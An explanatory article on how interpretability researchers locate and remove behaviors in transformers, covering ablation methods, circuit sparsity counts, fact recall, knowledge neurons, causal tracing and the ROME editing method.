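# How sparse learned behaviors are inside transformers, and whether sparsity helps remove them

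## Transformer parts, ablation and three meanings of removal

A large language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Nearly all such models are transformers, a network design introduced in 2017. Developers choose the training procedure, but not which of the model's billions of weights end up encoding a given fact or habit. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out after training by examining the model's internal computation as well as its outputs.

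Much of the field's appeal for AI safety comes from the hope that only a few parts of a model may be responsible for an unwanted behavior, and that someone could find them and switch them off. The behavior might be outputting a dangerous fact, agreeing with a user's mistakes, or misbehaving whenever a planted trigger phrase appears. How far that hope is justified depends on what counts as a part and what counts as removal.

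### The residual stream

At every token position a transformer carries a running list of numbers, a vector, with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned for that token in training. It then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads followed by an MLP (a multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block), and each of these computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. After n layers it is just a sum:

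h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₙ + mₙ

Here e is the embedding, a₁ is what the heads of layer 1 added, and m₁ is what its MLP added. A final matrix turns h into one score per token, called a logit, and the logits determine the probabilities. Transformers also rescale the vector at several points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that for a fixed input this mostly reweights the contributions, so h can still be treated approximately as a sum.

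The sum lets us define removing a part precisely, as deleting one term and adding up the rest. But layer 2 computed its terms from a stream that already contained a₁, so deleting a₁ can change every term after it.

### Heads, neurons, directions, features and weights

An attention head moves information between positions. At the current token, it gives the current position and each earlier one a weight, and the weights sum to one. It then takes the weighted average of what it extracts from those positions, transforms it, and adds the result to the current token's stream. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs are added together, so a researcher can delete one head without changing the outputs of the others in that layer.

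An MLP neuron works at a single position. It takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It then multiplies its fixed output vector by the result and adds that to the stream. An MLP layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has entries.

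Researchers also assign behaviors to directions. A direction is a fixed vector v of length 1, and the dot product h·v measures how strongly the corresponding property is present in the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would not change the model's behavior. The stream's individual entries are therefore no more special than other directions, which is a good reason not to look only at them. Neurons do have some special standing, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately.

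A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network trained to rewrite a transformer's activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. It might rewrite (5, 1, 1) as 4 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (1, 1, 1), with every other dictionary entry at zero. Training penalizes both the reconstruction error and the total size of the coefficients. Each dictionary entry is called a "feature", and ideally it stands for something a person can name. The reconstruction is only approximate, so it may miss part of a behavior.

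The smallest unit is a single weight. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) draw each nonzero weight as a line between two nodes, and they train models with mostly zero weights to keep the drawing readable. In this literature, a circuit is a set of components of any of these kinds and their connections that is thought to carry out a behavior.

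### Switching a part off

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative and continuing the model's computation. The choice of replacement matters, and an example with a stream of three numbers shows why.

Suppose the first number raises the logit of "Rome", the second raises the logits of place names in general, and the third raises the logit of "Paris". The prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" come from an example in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024). On the Colosseum prompt, one head adds (4, 1, 0) and everything else adds (1, 0, 1), for a total of (5, 1, 1). On the Louvre prompt, the same head adds (0, 1, 2). Assume for now that no later component reacts to the change.

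| Ablation of the head on the Colosseum prompt | Head's output becomes | Stream becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | (4, 1, 0) | (5, 1, 1) |
| Zero: replace with zeros | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Mean: replace with the average over both prompts | (2, 1, 1) | (3, 1, 2) |
| Resample: replace with its output on the Louvre prompt | (0, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 3) |

Zero ablation removes both the head's support for place names and its support for Rome. Mean and resample ablation leave the place-name entry at 1, because the head adds that amount on both prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) states that, in general, these two methods delete the information that varies across the reference prompts and keep what is constant. Mean and resample ablation also keep the model closer to its normal range of activity, whereas zero is an arbitrary value that the component may never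 produce.

The size of the effect also depends on how it is measured. Zero and resample ablation both lower the Rome entry from 5 to 1, but the Rome entry minus the Paris entry falls from 4 to 0 under zero ablation and from 4 to −2 under resample ablation. So a report that "ablating the head removed the behavior" is incomplete without the replacement, the reference prompts and the measure.

Mean and resample ablation can also give different results, even when both use the same prompts. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, explain that mean ablation inserts the average activation once, while resample ablation inserts many real activations in turn and averages their effects. For example, a later neuron might output the first number minus 3, or zero if that is negative. Mean ablation sets the first number to 3, so the neuron outputs 0. Resampling from both prompts sets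 it to 5 and then 1, so the neuron outputs 2 and then 0, which average to 1.

Removing a direction takes a different operation, called projecting it out:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Take v = (1/3, 2/3, 2/3), which has length 1. For h = (5, 1, 1) the dot product is 3, so the operation subtracts (1, 2, 2) and leaves (4, −1, −1), whose dot product with v is zero. All three entries changed, although the stream lost only one dimension. A later head can add along v again, so keeping the direction empty requires repeating the subtraction in later layers.

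Projection also removes part of any other property whose direction overlaps with v. If that property has unit direction u, and ρ = u·v, the squared length that survives is 1 − ρ² (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026, *Hidden, Not Deleted*). The Paris direction (0, 0, 1) has ρ = 2/3 and keeps 5/9. If two properties point in opposite directions along one line, removing one removes both. A slanted projection can leave u intact, but it must then stretch some other vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). This minimum is about 1.34 for the Paris direction, and it grows without limit as u and v approach the same line.

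Overlap of this kind is probably common because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. Superposition works when features are sparse, meaning that few are present on any one input, because overlapping features are then rarely active together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength t, the readings along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and a ReLU sets the two false readings to zero. If all three features are equally active, they cancel to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that state from one with no active features. The same geometry explains why one neuron can serve many behaviors.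 A neuron is a single axis, and many feature directions lie partly along it, so it may fire for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). A feature that lies partly along many axes is spread over many neurons. Deleting one neuron may therefore damage several behaviors without fully removing any of them. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large models, and finding neurons that respond to several features is not enough to prove it. Shi and colleagues show that rotating two perpendicular feature directions by 45 degrees produces such neurons even though the features do not overlap.

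### Necessary and sufficient

A set of components is necessary for a behavior if ablating the set stops the behavior. It is sufficient if the behavior survives when everything outside the set is ablated. Barez and colleagues turn both into scores:

- Necessity = 1 − (performance with the set ablated ÷ performance of the intact model)
- Sufficiency = performance with everything else ablated ÷ performance of the intact model

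Suppose a model gets 90% of prompts right when intact, 18% with the set ablated, and 63% with only the set working. The set then scores 0.8 for necessity and 0.7 for sufficiency.

Neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with logic gates. If an answer needs both head A and head B (an AND gate), each head is necessary but not sufficient. If either head is enough (an OR gate), each is sufficient but not necessary. In the OR case, a researcher who ablates one head at a time will see no effect and may wrongly drop both from the circuit. The researcher has to ablate both heads together to see that the pair is necessary.

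"Sufficient" also has a weaker meaning that is easy to confuse with the first. A researcher can run the model on a corrupted prompt and paste in one component's activation from a clean run, instead of ablating everything else. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head, which copies "Nobel" forward, and one later neuron, which combines the two words. Pasting in the neuron's clean activation is sufficient to restore "Prize" because that activation already includes the result of the head's work. If the researcher instead ablates everything except the neuron, the model can't produce "Prize" because the neuron no longer receives the words it combines.

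A part can also score high on necessity without being specific to the behavior. Deleting the embeddings, for example, would stop every behavior the model has. Barez and colleagues therefore want researchers to check unrelated behaviors as well, and to compare the result with those for random sets of the same size. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of prompt the researcher tried.

### What "removed" can mean

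Suppose the model in the earlier three-number stream example can output "Rome" only through one neuron. The neuron outputs x + b or zero, whichever is larger, where x is the stream's first number and b is the bias. With b = 0, the neuron outputs 5 on the Colosseum prompt.

Setting b to −5 makes the neuron output 0 on the Colosseum prompt and on any other test prompt where x is 5 or less. The output has stopped on the tested inputs, but a prompt that raises x to 8 still produces an output of 3.

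Or they could set the neuron's output vector to zero. Then no input can produce "Rome" through this neuron, so the mechanism is disabled on all inputs. But the head still adds its (4, 1, 0), and its weights still contain the link between the Colosseum and Rome, which another part of the model could use.

The most demanding edit would erase that link from the head and any other component that holds a copy, so that nobody could recover the information from the weights.

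These claims need different evidence. Testing a finite set of prompts can show that an output has stopped on those prompts, but not that a mechanism is disabled on every input. The structure of the network can sometimes show that, as with the zeroed output vector. The usual standard for lost information is a model trained from scratch without the relevant data. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for edits that come close to matching such a model, and would call the rest suppression, editing or something else. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) uses the same standard for what it calls true forgetting. It puts behavioral suppression at the other end of its scale and a weakening of the model's internal representations in between. Weakening a representation is close to disabling a mechanism but not identical,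 because a representation can fade while the mechanism that uses it stays intact.

Comparison with a model retrained without the target data suits some targets better than others. It is clear which data to leave out for a private document, but less clear for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France", which can be inferred from many other sentences. For refusal or flattery, there may be no well-defined set of data to leave out, and researchers must first specify what information should be removed, such as the model's ability to recognize a harmful request or only its habit of declining one.

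The three meanings of removal do not quite form a ranking from weak to strong. A researcher can disable a mechanism completely and still see the output, because something else produces it.

### How a behavior survives

Other components may compensate within the same forward pass, the single run from input to output. If the toy model had a later head that adds (3, 0, 0) whenever the first number is low, zero-ablating the original head would lower that number from 5 to 4 instead of to 1. This is self-repair, which McGrath and colleagues named the hydra effect. It requires no learning, because the weights stay frozen and the later head just receives a different input.

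A behavior can also survive ablation because other inputs produce it through a different path. For example, "Which city has the Colosseum?" might rely on a different head, in which case nothing has to compensate because the ablated head never mattered for that wording. The weights are frozen in this case too, but the survival is harder to notice than self-repair. Researchers can see self-repair on the prompts they are already testing, but they will find a second path only if they try a prompt that uses it.

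Finally, later training can restore the behavior. This changes the weights, so the retrained model is no longer the edited one. A network that never knew a fact can also learn it from examples, so the behavior's return doesn't prove that the removal failed. The amount of training needed is better evidence. In the toy model with b = −5, training has to change only one number, while a model with the link erased has to learn about the Colosseum from the beginning. Relearning tests are meant to measure that difference.

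## How the number of parts behind a behavior is counted

Researchers call a behavior sparse when a small share of a model's parts is responsible for it. That share depends on what they count as a part, how much of the behavior has to disappear, what the ablation puts in place of the part, and what they compare the result with. The claim means little unless they specify these choices, because different choices can give 1% or 20% for the same behavior in the same model, and both figures can be correct.

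### A measure

Suppose researchers rank a model's units by how much each seems to matter for a task, then ablate the top one, the top two, and so on. Let P be the intact model's score, P(k) the score with the top k units ablated, and G the score from guessing. The share of the behavior lost is

L(k) = (P − P(k)) / (P − G)

The count is the smallest k at which L(k) reaches a chosen threshold, such as 50% or 90%. When G is zero, L equals the necessity score defined earlier. On a test with four answer options, G is 25%, so a fall from 65% to 45% is a loss of half the behavior, even though the raw score fell by less than a third.

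The count is an upper bound because researchers don't test every combination of attention heads, and a better ranking of the heads might reach the threshold with fewer. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 1,024 heads, and there are about nine trillion ways to choose five of them.

Along with k, a paper should report the two checks that Barez and colleagues ask for, which are the damage to unrelated tasks and the effect of ablating random sets of the same size. The random sets should also have the same number of units in each layer as the target set. Early layers affect every later layer, so if the target set is in early layers, a random set spread evenly over the model may do less damage simply because fewer of its units are early.

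### A worked example: indirect object identification

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, 144 in all. The researchers generated prompts from 15 templates and scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name. Over 100,000 prompts, this difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

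A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified do roughly this. In the table, a head "attends to" the position it gives the most weight.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
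| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | Give the same signal by way of the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the last position and turn the name movers away from "John", the subject (S) |
| Name movers | 3 | At the last position, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
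| Backup name movers | 8 | Normally contribute little; take over if the name movers fail |

To test the circuit, the researchers ablated all the other heads and checked whether the model could still do the task. They used mean ablation, with averages taken over prompts that had the same templates but three unrelated names. Averages over ordinary IOI prompts would still encode that a name is repeated, because one name occurs twice in every such prompt. With only the circuit's heads working normally, the model kept 87% of its logit difference.

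The circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144. But each head acts at one position in the sentence, and the researchers ablated the circuit's own heads at every other position too. Counting each head at each position separately gives 144 × 16 = 2,304 units for a 16-token sentence, and the circuit takes up 1.1% of them, which is the percentage in the paper. Both percentages describe the same experiment, but the smaller one also depends on sentence length. With 32 tokens it would be about 0.6%, although the model would be the same.

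The number of heads also depends on the criteria for including them. A circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few weaker ones, came within 0.1 of the intact model's score of 3.56. This was closer than the full circuit came, but the smaller circuit predicted less accurately what the model does when some of its heads fail. The researchers set the cutoff for the backup group at an effect of 2%, which they call arbitrary.

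Counting only the necessary heads gives an even smaller number. With the circuit running alone, ablating just the four S-inhibition heads left a logit difference of 0.24. The count is therefore 4, 13 or 26 heads, depending on whether the aim is to stop the behavior, reproduce it, or also account for how the model responds to ablation. The choice of heads also matters. Ablating the three name movers, which write the answer, reduced the logit difference by only 5% because the backup heads compensated.

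All of these counts leave out the MLPs, which the researchers kept running throughout. Ablating the first MLP layer reversed the sign of the logit difference, and ablating all the later ones together brought it to −1.1. The 26 heads are therefore sufficient only in combination with the MLP layers, which contain 36,864 neurons. The researchers did not examine how many of those neurons the task needs.

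### Five heads out of a thousand

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, even for one narrow task. Bair, Xu and colleagues looked for a quick way to find the attention heads behind broader abilities in six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters (*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, 2026).

The simple way to find five heads is to ablate each head alone, keep the most damaging one, and repeat the search four more times with the chosen heads still off. With 1,024 heads this takes 5,120 evaluations. Bair and colleagues instead zero-ablated random groups of heads, recorded the model's accuracy for each group, and fitted the equation

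accuracy ≈ b + (sum of xⱼ over the ablated heads j)

Here b is the intact accuracy and xⱼ is the estimated effect of ablating head j. They fitted it with the Lasso, a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the xⱼ and so sets most of them to exactly zero. If only a few heads matter and their effects roughly add up, one or two hundred evaluations are enough to find good candidates. When one head can compensate for the loss of another, their effects don't add up, and the method treats the interaction as noise.

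The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after ablating the top five heads for each ability in three of the models. The number in parentheses is the average change on four general tests of language and knowledge.

| Model (number of heads) | School math | Python code | Swearing | Rhyming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B (1,024) | −40.6 (−1.0) | −11.7 (−0.7) | −80.0 (−0.5) | −18.3 (−2.7) |
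| Qwen 2.5 7B (784) | −60.5 (−1.0) | −34.9 (−3.7) | −61.2 (−0.3) | −27.7 (−3.6) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B (1,920) | −23.3 (−0.2) | −36.0 (−2.2) | −32.6 (−1.4) | −30.1 (−2.6) |

These effects are large and fairly specific for well under 1% of the heads. They also vary a lot, even within one model, which lost nearly all of its swearing but only a modest amount of coding ability. Some estimates are imprecise, and the standard deviation for swearing in Qwen 2.5 7B was about 30 points across three repetitions. The paper concludes that larger models localize abilities more strongly, but the math results support this only weakly. The 14B model lost much less math ability than the 7B one, and Llama 3.1 8B lost no more than its 3B relative.

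A drop in percentage points also doesn't translate directly into the measure above. A 40-point drop removes half the ability of a model that starts at 80% and all the ability of one that starts at 40%.

Ablating two heads lowered Llama's math performance by 35 points, and ablating more than five lowered it little further. Earlier work on arithmetic in this model had independently identified the same two heads and found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. This agreement is good evidence that the method finds real functional parts. The rest of the top five is less stable. With 100 evaluations, the method recovered on average only a third of the five heads that one-at-a-time ablation ranked highest. With 300 evaluations, it found sets of five whose ablation lowered performance by 52 points instead of 41, so the sets found with 100 were not the best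 available.

The heads are necessary for much of the ability but far from sufficient. When Bair and colleagues kept the task's heads and ablated most of the others, performance was poor. Their result supports the claim that math depends on five heads, but not that it is located in them.

Their data also show why the count must be reported together with damage to other tasks. Ablating a single head in Llama 3.1 8B's second layer lowered accuracy on two math tests by an average of 81 points, compared with about 50 for ablating all five math heads together. Judged on math alone, this would be the best math head in the model. But ablating it also lowered scores by 63 points on code and 38 on the general tests, and the model often repeated itself. The researchers call such heads universal and leave them out of their counts.

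The choice of other tasks can mislead too, by making a head look more specific to one behavior than it is. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the two smaller Llama models, ablating one head lowered the WMDP score to roughly the 25% expected from guessing, while the average on three general tests hardly changed. But the same ablation also lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of ordinary academic knowledge, to the level of guessing. The head probably helps the model answer multiple-choice knowledge questions, in which case the model may still reveal hazardous knowledge when asked in another way.

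### Heads whose removal helps

So far, removing a head has made performance worse, but the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small work against the right answer. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) searched for such heads in three models of about 3 billion parameters. They zero-ablated each head in turn on a discovery set of questions, then tried every combination of up to three heads from the ten best candidates. They chose one combination and tested it on held-out questions.

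Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations of model and task. The largest gain was SmolLM3's on arithmetic, from 70.4% to 83.5%. Llama 3.2 3B rose from 47.8% to 53.0% on Python problems, and most of the others gained one to three points. The smallest arithmetic gain was 14 more correct answers out of 1,000, which could be luck on its own, but chance is unlikely to explain gains in all twelve combinations on fresh questions.

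Nguyen and colleagues suggest why training would leave such heads in place, using a toy model that learns two tasks with a shared input U, which is +1 or −1 at random. Task A requires the model to ignore U, while task B requires it to add a × U to the answer. If the model gives U the weight t, the average squared error from U is t² on task A and (a − t)² on task B. The best compromise is t = a/2, which leaves an error of a²/4 on each task.

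The paper proves that, in this model, training from small initial weights concentrates the conflicting input in particular heads. If one head holds all of the weight on U, ablating it sets t to zero. The error on task A disappears, and the error on task B grows to a². The total error doubles, so keeping the head is better overall, but anyone who tests only task A will see an improvement from removing it. The researchers present this as one possible mechanism and do not claim that it explains the gains in the real models.

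A count of the heads behind a behavior must therefore record whether each head promotes or suppresses it. The two kinds can cancel within one set, so L(k) may fall as k grows, and a set with no net effect may contain several heads that matter. Ranking heads by absolute effect would also mix the two kinds.

### What random sets reveal

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, uses random controls more thoroughly than most. (This is a different Wang from the first author of the IOI paper.) Wang used the weights alone to score how well each head's output lines up with what later heads read, and sorted the heads into communities based on these scores. Wang then ablated the community that held most of a model's induction heads. These heads attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which lets the model copy.

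Each test prompt is 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. An intact model predicts the repeat far better than the first copy, and the difference in loss between the two measures copying.

In GPT-2 small, mean-ablating the five strongest induction heads removed 60.8% of this gap and raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.09 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Ablating random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed 0.5% of the gap. Ablating the whole community of 30 heads removed 94.7%, compared with 1.9% for matching random sets, and raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats. So k is at most 5 (3% of the model's heads) for a threshold of 60%, and at most 30 (21%) for a threshold of 90%.

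Results were less clear in other models. The table uses two kinds of random set, both as large as the community. One matches the community's number of heads in each layer, and the other contains only heads outside the community, from any layer. Each percentage is the share of copying destroyed, and a figure above 100% means the repeat became harder to predict than the first copy. The random sets for GPT-2 small are a new draw.

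| Model | Community | Community ablated | Random, same layers | Random, outside community |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 heads | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 heads | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 of 144 heads | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 443 of 1,024 heads | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

In Pythia 2.8B, random sets of heads from the same layers did almost as much damage as the community itself, but 222 of the 443 random heads were also in the community. The community contains more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so any set with the same number of heads in each layer must include many community heads. Sets from outside the community destroyed only 2.9%, which suggests that the community does matter, but those sets were distributed differently across layers, so neither comparison is conclusive. The community also contains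 43% of the model's heads, which makes it a poor example of sparsity.

GPT-Neo fails more clearly. Removing the heads in its same-layer control sets destroyed nearly all copying, even though only 2 of those 32 heads were also in the community. Without controls, the 101.3% would have looked like the best result after GPT-2 large. Wang treats this model as a caveat rather than as evidence.

The same study shows that the count depends heavily on the unit chosen. Wang projected two directions out of the residual stream at every layer, which destroyed 92.3% of copying in GPT-2 small. Copying therefore depends on 0.3% of the dimensions (2 of 768), compared with 21% of the heads. As a check, projecting out random pairs of directions destroyed only 0.2% of copying.

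It does much worse on unrelated text, where the ordinary loss rose by 1.6 nats. This means the probability it gives to the correct next token fell to about a fifth (as a geometric average). In Pythia 6.9B, removing two of 4,096 dimensions destroyed 89.5% of copying and raised the loss by 8.6 nats, which cut that probability by a factor of more than 5,000. The model lost far more than the ability to copy. Random controls alone would not have revealed this, because removing random directions is mostly harmless.

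Even a set that matches the target in size and layer may disturb the model by a different amount. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, therefore drew 5,000 random sets of three heads in GPT-2 small and kept the 16 closest to the three IOI name movers in depth, damage to the task and shift in the output. Their method for finding backup heads worked after they removed the name movers but failed after they removed the matched sets, so the amount of damage can't explain its success. This control takes a lot of computation, but it comes closest to separating the choice of heads from the amount of damage.

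### When the type of ablation changes the verdict

Zero ablation removes a head's average output, which mean ablation keeps. Later components adapted to that average during training, so Wang argues that removing it does extra damage and makes heads look more important than they are.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) encountered this difference in *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of models trained to reason step by step. In a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, they compared heads that joined the circuit for math problems during this training ("reasoning heads") with heads that were in the circuit only before it ("base heads"). The intact model scored 66.2 on problems from the AMC, an American school competition. Zeroing a group of reasoning heads lowered the score to 59.0, and zeroing a group of base heads lowered it to 53.0. In a pilot that used mean ablation and five heads per group, ablating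 either group lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. The base heads therefore appear to matter more than the reasoning heads under zero ablation, but about the same under mean ablation.

Park and colleagues chose zero ablation for their main experiments. Mean ablation needs reference prompts that line up position by position, as the IOI templates do, and open-ended math problems differ too much in length and content to give a good average. This is a reasonable argument that their mean ablation was a weak test, but it doesn't show that zero ablation is a better one. They therefore treat a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads when tested by removing them completely.

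Their results with a 7-billion-parameter model are a reason for more caution. Zeroing either reasoning heads or base heads raised its score on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition, from 40.0 to 53.3, and zeroing heads from a circuit for trivia questions raised it to 50.0. The exam has 30 problems, so each gain amounts to three or four problems. The three groups of heads supposedly have different roles, but zeroing each gave about the same benefit, which looks more like noise, or a general effect of zeroing, than an effect specific to any group.

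Bair et al. and Nguyen et al. also used zero ablation. Performance on general tests dropped only slightly, so zeroing the math heads probably did not simply break the model, but some of the measured damage may still come from removing the heads' average output. It is still unknown how many heads either study would find with mean ablation.

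## Where facts are looked up, and whether editing there works

Researchers also use ablation and related tests to find where in a model something happens, hoping to then change the weights there. Facts suit this work because they are easy to test. A fact here has three parts: a subject (Joe Montana), a relation (the sport he plays) and an attribute (football). The prompt "Joe Montana plays the sport of" gives the subject and the relation, and researchers check whether the model supplies the attribute.

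### From the name to the sport

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters) process prompts of this kind. They used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly, and describe three steps in recalling a fact.

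In the early and middle layers, the model collects attributes of the subject at the last token of the name. They can be read by multiplying the residual stream at that position by the matrix that normally produces the final logits. At layer 22 of GPT-J, the highest-scoring tokens for Joe Montana include "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". Because the name comes first in the prompt, the model collects these attributes before the relation appears. The MLPs add most of them. Silencing ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position in GPT-2 XL lowered the share of top tokens related to the subject by about 88%, while silencing attention layers lowered it by less than 30%.

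Next, the relation reaches the last position of the prompt, here "of". Blocking that position's attention to the tokens outside the name, over several neighboring layers, cut the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking its attention to the name cut the probability by up to 60%, and this effect peaked in later layers than the effect of blocking the other tokens.

Finally, attention heads in the upper layers extract the attribute that fits the prompt. For 68% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, the model's answer was the top-scoring token in the output of at least one attention layer at the last position, compared with 31% for MLP layers. The heads do more than copy the strongest attribute, since the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's residual stream.

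Some of the facts are also in the attention heads' weights. Geva and colleagues examined cases where attention supplied the answer. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, they found a head whose weights linked the subject directly to the attribute. In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread over 150 of its 1,200 heads. An edit that removed a fact from the MLPs could leave such a link in place.

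*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) breaks down the last step for prompts of exactly this form. Subject heads attend to the name and promote its attributes, including ones that the prompt doesn't call for. Relation heads attend to "plays the sport of" and promote sports in general, whoever the athlete is. Mixed heads do both, and MLPs also promote sports in general. The answer wins because these contributions add up, as in this example with made-up logits:

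| Contribution | "football" | "quarterback" | "tennis" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads and MLPs | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Neither row is enough to single out "football". Ablating either group makes the answer less certain but leaves it among the candidates, so it is hard to locate the lookup in one part.

### Knowledge neurons

Researchers were trying to locate individual facts before they had this picture of the stages. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, worked with BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in blanked-out words. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, and scored each MLP neuron by

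score = w̄ × ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation, P(w) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is w, and P′ is the slope of P. The method moves the neuron from zero to its normal activation in 20 small steps and adds up the slopes. As written, the formula varies only one neuron, so the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), the probability lost when that neuron alone is zeroed out. The method therefore misses interchangeable neurons, just as ablating one neuron at a time does.

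For each prompt, the researchers kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one. Some of these might respond to the wording instead of the fact, so they compared several phrasings of the same fact and kept only the neurons shared by most phrasings. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864. But they had adjusted the cutoff for "most" until the average for each relation was between two and five, so the small number is partly their choice and doesn't measure how many neurons BERT needs.

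Zeroing a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing the most active neurons instead lowered it by only 1.5%, so the method finds neurons that matter more than their neighbors. Facts with different relations shared almost none of their knowledge neurons. But because the chance of guessing correctly is close to zero, four neurons account for less than a third of the behavior on the measure from the previous section.

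### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked at which layer and token position the model's activations begin to carry a fact. Their method, causal tracing, compares three runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The relation is intact, but the model has lost much of the information about the subject and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
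3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved activation, at one layer and one position. The rest of the model then runs as usual.

The recovery is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Repeating the restored run for every layer and position shows where restoring an activation raises that probability.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of these points. Restoring states near the end of the prompt in the last layers also recovered a lot, as expected, because the model is about to produce the answer there. Restoring only what the MLPs had added at the subject's last token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

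As in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example, a large recovery doesn't show which weights produced the information. To narrow this down, Meng and colleagues restored early states while holding the later MLP outputs at the same position at their corrupted values. The early states then lost most of their effect, so that effect had depended on the middle MLPs. Holding attention fixed in the same way made no such difference. They therefore proposed that middle-layer MLPs store facts and look them up at the last token of the subject. They also conjectured that any of these layers could store a given fact equally well.

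### What ROME edits

If this proposal was right, changing one such MLP should be enough to change a fact. Meng and colleagues built Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, to test this. They treat the second weight matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a lookup table. The layer's neuron activations are a key k, and the vector the layer adds to the residual stream is the value Wk.

Suppose someone wants the model to answer that Joe Montana plays tennis. ROME first computes the key k* for his name, averaged over 50 short random contexts. It then searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "tennis" when the layer outputs it, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Joe Montana is a". Finally it replaces W with

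W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

where C describes how keys vary together over ordinary Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. If C were the identity matrix, the output for any other key k would shift by (v* − Wk*) × (k·k*)/(k*·k*). An athlete whose key is perpendicular to Montana's would keep his old sport, while one for whom that last ratio is one half would get half the shift toward tennis.

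ROME thus replaces what one layer outputs for one name. It doesn't search for other copies of the old fact or erase them.

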